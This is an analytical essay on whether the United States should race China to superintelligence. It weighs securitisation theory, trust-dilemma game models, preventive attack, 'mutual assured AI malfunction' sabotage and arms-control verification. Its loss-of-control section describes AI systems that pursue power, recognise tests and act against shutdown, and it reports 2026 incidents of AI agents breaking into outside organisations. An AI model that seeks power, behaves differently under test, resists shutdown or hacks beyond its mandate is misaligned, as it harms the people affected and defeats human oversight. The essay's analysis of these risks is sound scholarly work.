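AI companies and their investors also cite China when they argue against regulation. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare quotes similar advertisements in favour of a moratorium on state AI laws. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support.

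These interests, like the incentives behind the AGI hype that Lindsay mocks, are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. If Aschenbrenner believes his forecast, we would expect him to invest in it. Companies on both sides of the dispute over chip exports also have a financial interest, so having one can't be enough to discredit an argument. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, says that export controls are misguided and that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic favours the controls, which would also hold back some of its competitors.

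Governments have reason to check such claims because experts have misled them before. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. Deogin adds that the physicist Edward Teller, one of the scientists to whom Aschenbrenner compares his circle, helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities during the 1980s debate over missile defence. But American intelligence also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, so this history is a reason to check each claim about China rather than discount them all.

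### National survival and human survival

Deogin mainly objects that Aschenbrenner's description of the danger makes it harder to deal with. The objection is based on the work of Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, just after finishing a dissertation on why great powers fail to act together against threats to everyone. Buzan and Wæver had coined "macrosecuritisation" for cases in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, and Sears studied cases in which it is all of humanity.

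Sears's abstract, reproduced in the forum tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, gives three case studies: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the convention against biological weapons, and AI since 2014. He argues that two accounts of the danger compete in such cases. One is that the technology threatens humanity, so states should restrain themselves together, and the other is that a rival with the technology threatens the nation, which therefore needs to get ahead. When the second account prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the technology, and joint action fails.

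Sears thought three conditions decide which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of the people making the case at home, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. All three now seem to favour the national account of AI. China has been catching up with the United States for decades, companies that profit from a race have easy access to the White House, and Trump says whoever wins AI wins.

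Deogin infers that Aschenbrenner chose the account with the worse record. The cases are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because rivalry between great powers could cause both the national account and the failure to cooperate. If so, changing the language would not achieve much. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, trace the failure over atomic energy partly to the system of sovereign states, which they think inclines policymakers to treat global threats as permanent. The successes that Deogin lists also required relatively little sacrifice. Governments could give up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer because industry found substitutes, and no country lost a war for lack of them. Giving up superintelligence would be a much greater sacrifice if Aschenbrenner is right about what it can do.

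Deogin also argues that a lead might not provide the time for safety work that Aschenbrenner expects. Once officials believe that national survival depends on AI, they may keep racing even when no rival is close, just as most Manhattan Project scientists kept working after they knew there was no German bomb. To use the lead for safety work, the government would have to stop treating AI as a race just after justifying its AI project on those grounds.

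This is a serious problem for his plan, though security officials also worry about losing control of their own weapons. In the 1960s, at the height of the arms race, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorized use. Unlike those locks, which did not slow the arms race, a six-month pause would slow AI development.

Later events have weakened another of Deogin's arguments. Deogin suggested that AGI might be so expensive that only a government convinced of a national emergency would pay for it, so the emergency language would itself bring AGI closer. American companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres without a government project.

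### A shorter list of threats

Kunadu drew on the same theory but thought it was probably too late to stop Americans treating AI as a security matter. He proposed instead that they be more precise about which parts of AI are dangerous. He was most worried about companies releasing very capable models for anyone to download, sudden acceleration in what AI can do, and armed forces building AI into weapons. He did not think every advance towards superintelligence should count as a threat.

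His example is the reaction to DeepSeek's R1. Americans worried that the company was Chinese, but he thinks they should have worried that anyone could download a model that capable. By treating R1 as a Chinese threat, they encouraged China to become more self-sufficient and missed a chance to establish a norm against releasing the most dangerous models.

Kunadu supports the proposal with a nuclear precedent that doesn't quite fit. He writes that distinguishing "strategic" weapons, meant to cripple a whole country, from "tactical" ones, meant for the battlefield, allowed strict regulation of the tactical ones while leaving countries their strategic deterrents. The main treaties, SALT and START, did roughly the opposite by limiting strategic weapons. No treaty has limited short-range battlefield weapons, although the American and Soviet presidents both withdrew thousands of them in 1991. The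 precedent still shows that rivals can agree to limit one category of weapon without limiting others.

Kunadu's list would be difficult to apply to AI. If Aschenbrenner is right about an intelligence explosion, sudden acceleration and progress towards superintelligence are the same thing. A norm against open release might also look to Beijing like a measure against China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke explain in The Wire China that the Chinese government has championed open models, which earn it goodwill and get developers around the world to build on Chinese technology. Even so, the list has an advantage over Aschenbrenner's argument, because a government could adopt it without deciding that another country was the enemy.

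### A threat can be constructed and real

One objection is that a constructed threat can also be real. Somebody had to persuade President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible, and it was. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that an issue can be securitised without endangering a state's survival, as long as someone has convincingly portrayed it as doing so. Securitisation does not show that the danger is false either. The theory explains why people accept a claim, but judging whether the claim is true requires other evidence.

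By 2026 officials had more of that evidence. Claude Mythos Preview had upended cybersecurity, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations. A minister responsible for a power grid would be negligent to ignore this evidence on the grounds that security is a social construction.

These incidents show that AI can do serious damage by hacking, so any government has reason to protect its networks and to worry about what a hostile state could do with such a system. But they do not show that China is close to superintelligence or is trying to build it. In both companies' cases, American systems did things their developers had not intended, which fits the view that AI itself is the danger at least as well as the view that China is.

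### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China is clearly competing with the United States in AI. Premise 4 is the narrower claim that China will race for superintelligence because of the power it would bring. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that it was largely Americans who said this race was happening, and that they said so before there was one. He calls the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and his co-authors quote.

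Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit it to a particular path. The country's chief economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which were important technologies but did not give the first country to have them permanent control over other countries.

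Chinese companies also spend less on AI than American ones. Transformer points out that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Zhipu is small. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, which is still far less than the largest American companies spend. More importantly, Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would need.

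However, low spending might reflect a lack of chips more than a lack of ambition. Chinese companies can't buy as many of the best chips as American companies can, so they have good reason to concentrate on efficiency and on putting AI to use. If chips are the main constraint, a change in export controls could change their behaviour even if their goals stayed the same.

The best evidence that China is racing comes from company statements. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, calling superintelligence the ultimate goal. But the Chinese government may not share these ambitions. American companies had the same ones for years before their government took much interest. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed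 AGI institute in Beijing, thinks an AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that China takes the risks of AI seriously. It set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes in February 2025, its premier has called for global cooperation on keeping AI controllable, and in September 2026 it agreed to a dialogue on AI with the United States. This is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than the strategy documents are, because a government can worry about safety and still race, as the leading American laboratories do.

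The case against premise 4 has other limits. Much of it comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the chapter, co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and co-authored the study on which Transformer based its account. A secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan, just as the Manhattan Project did not appear in Roosevelt's speeches, although its data centres would be hard to hide. It would also be odd for a government with such a programme to let its companies publish their best models.

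A larger problem is that nearly all of this evidence predates the summer of 2026. Aschenbrenner claimed only that Chinese leaders would come to believe in AGI, not that they already did. The hacking incidents of 2026 are the kind of event that might convince them.

The evidence up to early 2026 suggests that the Chinese state was not racing to superintelligence, though it is a weaker guide to what China will do next. This gives little support to the usual argument for an American race, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes as the claim that China would race whatever the United States did, so America loses nothing by racing too. The claim that China would race if the United States did is much more plausible. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant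 told the group that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark can't show how the leadership reacted, but a government that expected its main rival to gain a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to start racing, even if it had not planned to.

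## Does racing make war and loss of control more likely?

If China would race only because the United States did, both countries could become less safe by trying to protect themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind, even if no one wants a war. If the United States built missile interceptors only to defend its cities, China might still fear that America planned to strike first and block the retaliation, and might build more missiles.

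Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress on a border alarms hardly any neighbours, because it can't be moved forward to attack them. The dilemma is worst when a weapon favours the attacker and looks the same whatever its owner intends, since a state that waits to learn those intentions may lose.

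Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that it will help defenders on land, because attacking troops have to cross ground where better sensors can find them. AI clearly does badly on Jervis's other question, whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. A data centre looks the same from a satellite whether its models are answering customers' questions or planning an air campaign, and its owner can switch from one to the other by running different software.

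Governments also can't measure a rival's AI by counting it, as they can with missiles. They can estimate how many chips a rival has, but a country with better algorithms gets more out of the same chips. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each expect to win a war. One side might also enter a crisis much weaker than it believes because hackers have compromised its systems without its knowledge.

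### Turning the realist's assumptions against racing

An AGI realist can accept all this and answer that losing the race would be worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the realist's assumptions and argue that they count against racing. They accept premise 2 and also assume, without argument, that governments know a lead would be decisive and care above all about survival.

The first danger they draw from these assumptions is war. Like Aschenbrenner, they recognise that a country about to lose the race would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres. They add that China might use hackers or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

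- China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no race to win.
- America might hide the project, but this would be very hard, because the project would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close, and America would have no lead to spend on safety.

Spying doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal American research, the United States loses much of its lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to use force.

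The argument about awareness is weaker than it looks, because Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to take AGI seriously later, and a country can sensibly prepare for a rival that hasn't started yet. But the head start would have to last until the project was finished, and an American crash programme would probably get China's attention.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which players regularly went to war when they fell behind. Players risk nothing by starting a war in a game, so this is weak evidence of how real governments would act.

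The second danger they describe is that people lose control of the superintelligence. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that premise 2 makes it more likely and its consequences worse. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and a sudden improvement would leave researchers little time to learn to control a much more capable system.

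The point about severity is hard to dispute. The point about probability depends more on the technology than on racing, because a careful developer would face the same sudden improvement. Racing adds to the risk by drawing people and chips away from safety research and by giving developers more to lose if they pause.

If the United States avoided a war and kept control of the superintelligence, the few people directing it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. A coup would be much easier, because the plotters would not need human soldiers. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race adds to this third danger because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public oversight.

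This is a good objection to premise 6, but it fits poorly with their own assumptions. A coup in Washington would leave the American state standing, so a government that cared only about national survival might not count it as a loss. Officials who expected to end up in charge might even welcome it. A realist can also reply that a small risk of dictatorship at home might be better than a large risk of Chinese domination.

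### The race as a game

People who think a race is unavoidable often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The table shows each outcome's value to one country, first if winning alone is worth 5 and then if it is worth 3.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
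|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if winning alone is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |

If winning alone is worth 5, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, though they would have gotten 4 each if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

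Now suppose the danger of losing control cuts the value of winning alone to 3. Each country is still better off racing if its rival races, but it is now better off holding back if its rival holds back. Both prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

The choice now depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, then on average holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above two thirds.

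Cooperation is possible in a trust dilemma but not necessarily likely, because the United States and China would have to trust each other a lot. A government that thought its rival equally likely to race or hold back would expect a payoff of 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint, so it would race.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and uses numbers under which cooperation is much easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do the same. The last column of this table shows how likely a rival must be to hold back before a country should hold back too.

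| Version of the game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

If only 11 percent is enough, a country could hold back even with quite poor information about its rival. But these numbers are only illustrative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters. That order is enough to show that the game is a trust dilemma, but not how much trust the players need.

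Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs in three steps. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead might not be decisive. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate can reduce the risks, for example by sharing safety research. Without this last step, mutual restraint would be no better than racing alone, and racing would still be the safer choice. Their conclusion therefore depends on rivals cooperating well, which realists doubt.

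Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum understate their case in another respect. A country that races alone could also lose control of its AI, but their game doesn't directly lower its payoff for that risk. If the risk were so great that racing against a rival was worse than letting the rival win, a country should hold back whatever the other did. They raise this possibility in a footnote, since human extinction may be much worse than foreign domination, but leave it out of the game.

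A government might still choose to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad. Leaders who cared only about national survival would build it.

But the example leaves out war, the first danger in Katzke and Futerman's own argument. If building superintelligence also brought an independent 15 percent chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5 percent, and holding back would be slightly safer. Nobody knows the real figures, and small changes in them can reverse the decision.

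The example also treats China's behaviour as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, because the rival sees a greater need to keep up and less chance of mutual restraint. They don't say what the United States should do if China were certain to race regardless, a case they think is unrealistic. The evidence that China had not been racing by early 2026 supports their view.

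### Preventive attack

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, not to forestall an imminent assault. Israel did this in 1981, when it bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States never attacked it. Neither Iraq nor China had nuclear weapons at the time. An attack on American or Chinese data centres today would be much more dangerous for the attacker, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

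Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a race would lead to war only if leaders had a motive for using force and decided that force was a good idea despite the likely consequences. Katzke and Futerman are more convincing about the motive than about the decision.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why leaders might decide against an attack. Many politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. An attack might also fail to stop the rival's programme. Finally, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and here they cite a 2025 RAND paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues also wrote "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't"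 for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Chinese leaders might also be content to let the United States go first. Mueller suggests they could follow closely behind and expect to make better use of the technology. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy research they hoped to copy.

Most of these reasons would weaken as superintelligence got closer. If Chinese leaders had clear evidence of an intelligence explosion in America, they would no longer think superintelligence was science fiction, and they might have only months to act. Rendall and his co-authors note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. China might take a similar risk to avoid losing its nuclear deterrent altogether. So the low risk of preventive attack now is not good evidence that the risk would be low late in a race.

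The leading country, too, might attack first. Mueller points out that a state with AGI could use force to keep its advantage. This follows fairly naturally from premise 3, because a lead is more likely to last if the leader stops everyone else from catching up.

A race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which would give both sides another reason to fight over it.

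Mueller assumes wars don't start by accident, and says the historical evidence for this is strong. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI could change that. In his chapter he describes a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other so quickly that leaders can't stop the fighting before it does great harm. Past wars are a poor guide to this danger because people made the decisions in them.

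### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the motive for preventive attack to keep the peace. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating reply. Under MAIM, a state would have little reason to try to build superintelligence for itself, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

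They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and they propose ways to make that situation stable. Their plan has an advantage over a treaty because it relies on each country's fear of the other rather than on trust.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, however. Under nuclear deterrence, a country faces retaliation if it attacks, whereas under MAIM a country that has attacked no one faces threats over a project it may say is for medicine or business. The country's rivals would also have to decide how much progress was too much, while a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

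MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Mueller lists three ways to discourage a preventive attack: protect the target so well that the attack will probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or give the rival a reason to prefer the status quo. A government that protected its data centres well enough would be safer from sabotage, but would also remove the threat that MAIM depends on. The tighter security that Aschenbrenner wants for American laboratories would have the same effect.

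Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could help projects find and fix their security flaws. If sabotage and hacking no longer worked, missiles would be the only way left to stop a rival's project. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence might then bomb a data centre and start a nuclear war. MAIM also requires leaders on both sides to understand the threat and believe it, and a leader who didn't could provoke an attack without meaning to.

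Even a successful attack might only delay superintelligence. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country build it without a huge data centre. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme, and a country that lost a data centre might do the same with AI.

Other critics have focused on the threats themselves. Rendall and colleagues cite Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr's commentary on the proposal in the dispute over whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They also cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's critique, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", and Burdette and Demelash's paper for the doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over another's AI. This doubt is a problem for MAIM, which can't deter anyone unless its threats are believed. If everybody does believe them, though, a false alarm could lead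 to war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence completely. It might slow AI development long enough for more safety research and negotiation. A race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk would be greater. MAIM therefore seems more useful as a temporary emergency measure than as a permanent arrangement.

### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI. The first risk is easy to overlook when America is ahead. By racing, the United States could provoke China into trying much harder and lose a lead it might otherwise have kept.

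They complain that scholars of international relations have mostly studied narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and have neglected the third risk. The volume by Kreps and colleagues partly supports this complaint, even though it is about AGI. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI will start wars on its own as unlikely and avoidable, at least for now, and Fearon leaves loss of control aside. Brundage discusses loss of control, but he comes from AI policy rather than international relations. Even without technical expertise, political scientists can study how rivalry affects how careful governments are, which matters however hard a superintelligence is to control.

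Developers train an AI system partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they mostly don't know why the system behaves that way. Many goals can lead to the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. Some systems can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a system with the wrong goals might try to gain power.

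Rendall and his co-authors compare this with the realist argument that states seek power whatever else they want. They think people and AI could face a security dilemma of their own. People might want to shut down an AI because they fear it, and the AI might act first because it expects them to shut it down.

The likelihood of losing control of AI is very uncertain. Rendall and his co-authors report that in a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. But a system can seek power without succeeding. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are better evidence than the survey that AI systems will break rules to achieve a goal, though OpenAI could still stop those agents.

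Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how racing would increase the danger. In the model, a developer can safely handle AI up to a certain level of ability, which rises with progress in safety research. As its best system improves, the developer has to stop or slow down if the system is about to pass that level. A developer that can't risk falling behind by stopping gains little from learning that its next system is dangerous.

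Racing also leaves less time to study each system. If racing cuts the time between a laboratory's model releases from 12 months to six, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a more capable one replaces it. This is a good answer to the objection that a slowdown would hold back safety research because researchers need advanced models. They would still get the same models, only later, and would have longer to work with each one. The answer would be weaker if AI systems could do most of the safety research themselves, since they might do much more of it in six months than people could in a year.

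Technical safety research would solve only some of the problems, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that someone could misuse an obedient AI to take over the world, that fear of an AI monopoly could cause a war, and that rapid change could lead to social collapse. Competition might also push people to hand more and more decisions to machines, even if each machine did what its owner wanted. Preventing these outcomes would require laws and agreements, which take time to make.

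Brundage sees signs that competition is already making companies less careful. In 2023 they sometimes tested a model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only a few days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor did. Brundage acknowledges that some of the faster testing may reflect better methods. The companies' pauses in 2026 show that competition has not removed all restraint.

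A government race could be harder to stop than a commercial one. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat by communism was worse than nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials could similarly accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### The case for going faster

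Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, uses the security dilemma to argue for faster development. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period will be the one before AGI, when governments know that it is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. They may assume the worst and act on it. The sooner this period ends, the fewer chances they will have to make such a mistake.

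Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises safer. If an American president were considering a blockade, an AGI could estimate how China would interpret it, how it would affect the economy and how the conflict might spread. Rival governments could run such simulations separately but agree on common methods, so that they at least had similar expectations. Kreps doesn't think they would need to share their models or training data.

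Better forecasts could prevent some wars. But a government would have to trust a system trained on incomplete and possibly false information about its enemy, and the enemy would try to mislead it. Kreps recognises that AI could reinforce leaders' mistakes if they treated its answers as neutral truth. A forecast also can't remove a real conflict of interest. If China correctly predicted that an American superintelligence would disarm it, it would be more tempted to attack.

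Kreps's main historical example, the early nuclear age, doesn't support her argument very well. She blames uncertainty for crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. But the atomic bomb arrived in 1945, and both superpowers had it by 1949. The Korean War began in 1950 and the Cuban crisis in 1962, so the arrival of a powerful technology evidently did not end the uncertainty about how rivals would use it.

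The risks of racing also depend heavily on when AGI arrives. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so governments would spend a long time guessing about each other's progress. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, going faster would shorten the period of uncertainty only slightly and would leave nuclear powers even less time to protect their deterrents.

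Kreps assumes governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and other signs. She admits that openness poses a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. The editors of the volume suggest that her disagreement with Brundage may depend on whether competition makes openness less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect it to, and Aschenbrenner's plan calls for much tighter secrecy. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty but make it more intense, so Kreps's argument gives little support to the race Aschenbrenner wants.

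## Could rivals agree to slow down?

In a trust dilemma, both countries would rather hold back together than race, but each needs to be fairly sure that the other will hold back. An agreement could give them that assurance. Premise 5 is that no agreement to slow down would hold. Aschenbrenner's best argument for it, in Situational Awareness, is that a government will take the risks of superintelligence seriously only once it believes that superintelligence is close. By then it will also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent. So by the time the United States and China are willing to negotiate, each will also have a strong reason to cheat.

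Arms control specialists use "breakout" to mean breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before anyone can respond. Aschenbrenner thinks breakout would be too easy with AI. Each government would also fear that the other was about to try, so even one that wanted the agreement to last might break it.

He adds that climate treaties have gone badly, although climate change is "a dramatically easier problem". But the comparison leaves out who bears the damage. A country that burns coal keeps all the electricity and shares the damage with everyone else, while a country that lost control of a superintelligence would probably be among the first victims. A government that really feared this would have less reason to cheat, though officials who trusted their own engineers might still gamble.

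### Detection and response

An agreement needs a good enough chance of detecting a breach in time, and a response that makes the breach unprofitable. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out these conditions in a mathematical model. Suppose a secret programme has a chance *s* of succeeding in any given month. If it doesn't succeed, the rival has a chance *d* of detecting it that month. A country that complies gets a reward *R*, which it loses if its rival finds out that it cheated. Success is worth *G* more than getting caught. Leaving aside the cost of the programme and any preference for earlier rewards, cheating does not pay as long as

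[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *s* × *G*

The cheater loses the reward even if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon would be obvious. The table uses made-up values to show the lowest monthly chance of detection that would deter cheating.

| Chance of success each month | Success worth 4 times the reward | Success worth 8 times the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 37% |
| 10% | 33% | 78% |

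Faster AI progress raises the chance each month that a rival could break an agreement and pull ahead, and a more decisive lead makes doing so more valuable. Both make the agreement harder to keep, as Aschenbrenner argues.

However, the model also has the surprising result that a large prize is not enough to rule out an agreement, which counts against him. If inspectors could see everything relevant without learning anything of military use, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how great the temptation or how slow the response. Inspectors would spot a breach at once, and both countries would then be no worse off than if they had never signed.

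A halt could leave the country that complied worse off. If it had closed its data centres and let its researchers go, it might need months to restart. It could keep everything ready instead, but then its rival would have to worry that it could break the agreement and resume work faster.

An agreement that stopped development before AI could do most AI research would give inspectors much more time to catch a secret project. Suppose such a project needed 20 months of ordinary research to gain a decisive advantage. If AI had already made research ten times faster, the project would take two months, and inspectors who visited every three months could miss it entirely. But governments would have to sign such an early agreement before they had seen the best evidence of the danger.

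The size of the existing lead matters too. If the United States were eight months ahead and both countries stopped, China would be agreeing to stay behind. If only the United States slowed down, it would be giving up its lead. Even with perfect inspections, either government could refuse unless it got something in return, such as a trade concession.

Some critics of arms control doubt that governments would respond to a breach at all. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues in an August 2026 paper that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. There is some truth in this, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles but did not leave the treaty until 2019.

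The United States also persisted with a complaint about an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and won. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. In both cases the dispute lasted five or six years, and the United States could safely wait that long because neither violation threatened its nuclear deterrent. It could not safely wait that long if a lead of a few months in AI were decisive.

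### Why states refuse inspections

States rarely accept inspections, which is odd if inspections can make almost any agreement work. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors checking for cheating may also find out where a country's defences are weak, or recruit spies. A country therefore has to be open enough to reassure its rival but not so open that the rival would do better by attacking. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

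Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which ended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The United States knew that Iraq had successfully hidden programmes before, so it took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. This suspicion contributed to the 2003 war, although Iraq no longer had the weapons.

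Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how weak those forces were. The great powers were still able to limit battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, because spies could count the ships without inspections. Aschenbrenner cites the same treaty as an example of disarmament during rapid technological change making the world less stable. Both readings have some support. The limits lasted until the end of 1936 and then collapsed. The other navies had plenty of warning, because Japan had announced two years earlier that it would leave and battleships took years to build. An AI company could start a forbidden training run in an afternoon, which would give rivals much less warning.

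During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could watch with its own satellites. They accepted inspections in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate medium-range missiles. For years afterwards, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at an American plant in Utah. The inspectors checked what left the factories, which revealed much less than touring the production lines would have.

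### Data centres, chips and model weights

Large data centres are easy to find, but satellites can't show what the computers inside are doing, so inspectors would have to go in. A single building could contain customers' data, military projects and the weights of a company's best model. If Aschenbrenner is right that someone could explain the most valuable methods in a one-hour call, an inspector could pass them on without copying a file. Inspectors would also learn how the cooling and power systems worked, which would be useful for sabotage.

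Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky when civilian firms own the sites and the country has a free press, because inspectors then have fewer secrets to discover. American AI companies partly fit this description. The government project that Aschenbrenner expects would not, because it would do AI research under tight secrecy alongside military work. His plan would therefore make the treaty, which he already considers fanciful, harder to achieve.

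Chips are easier to monitor than software, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors could record each chip as it left. But Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could already make chips good enough for large AI systems, at perhaps two to three times the cost. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. They would also have to stop smuggling. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentioned scrutiny of alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips.

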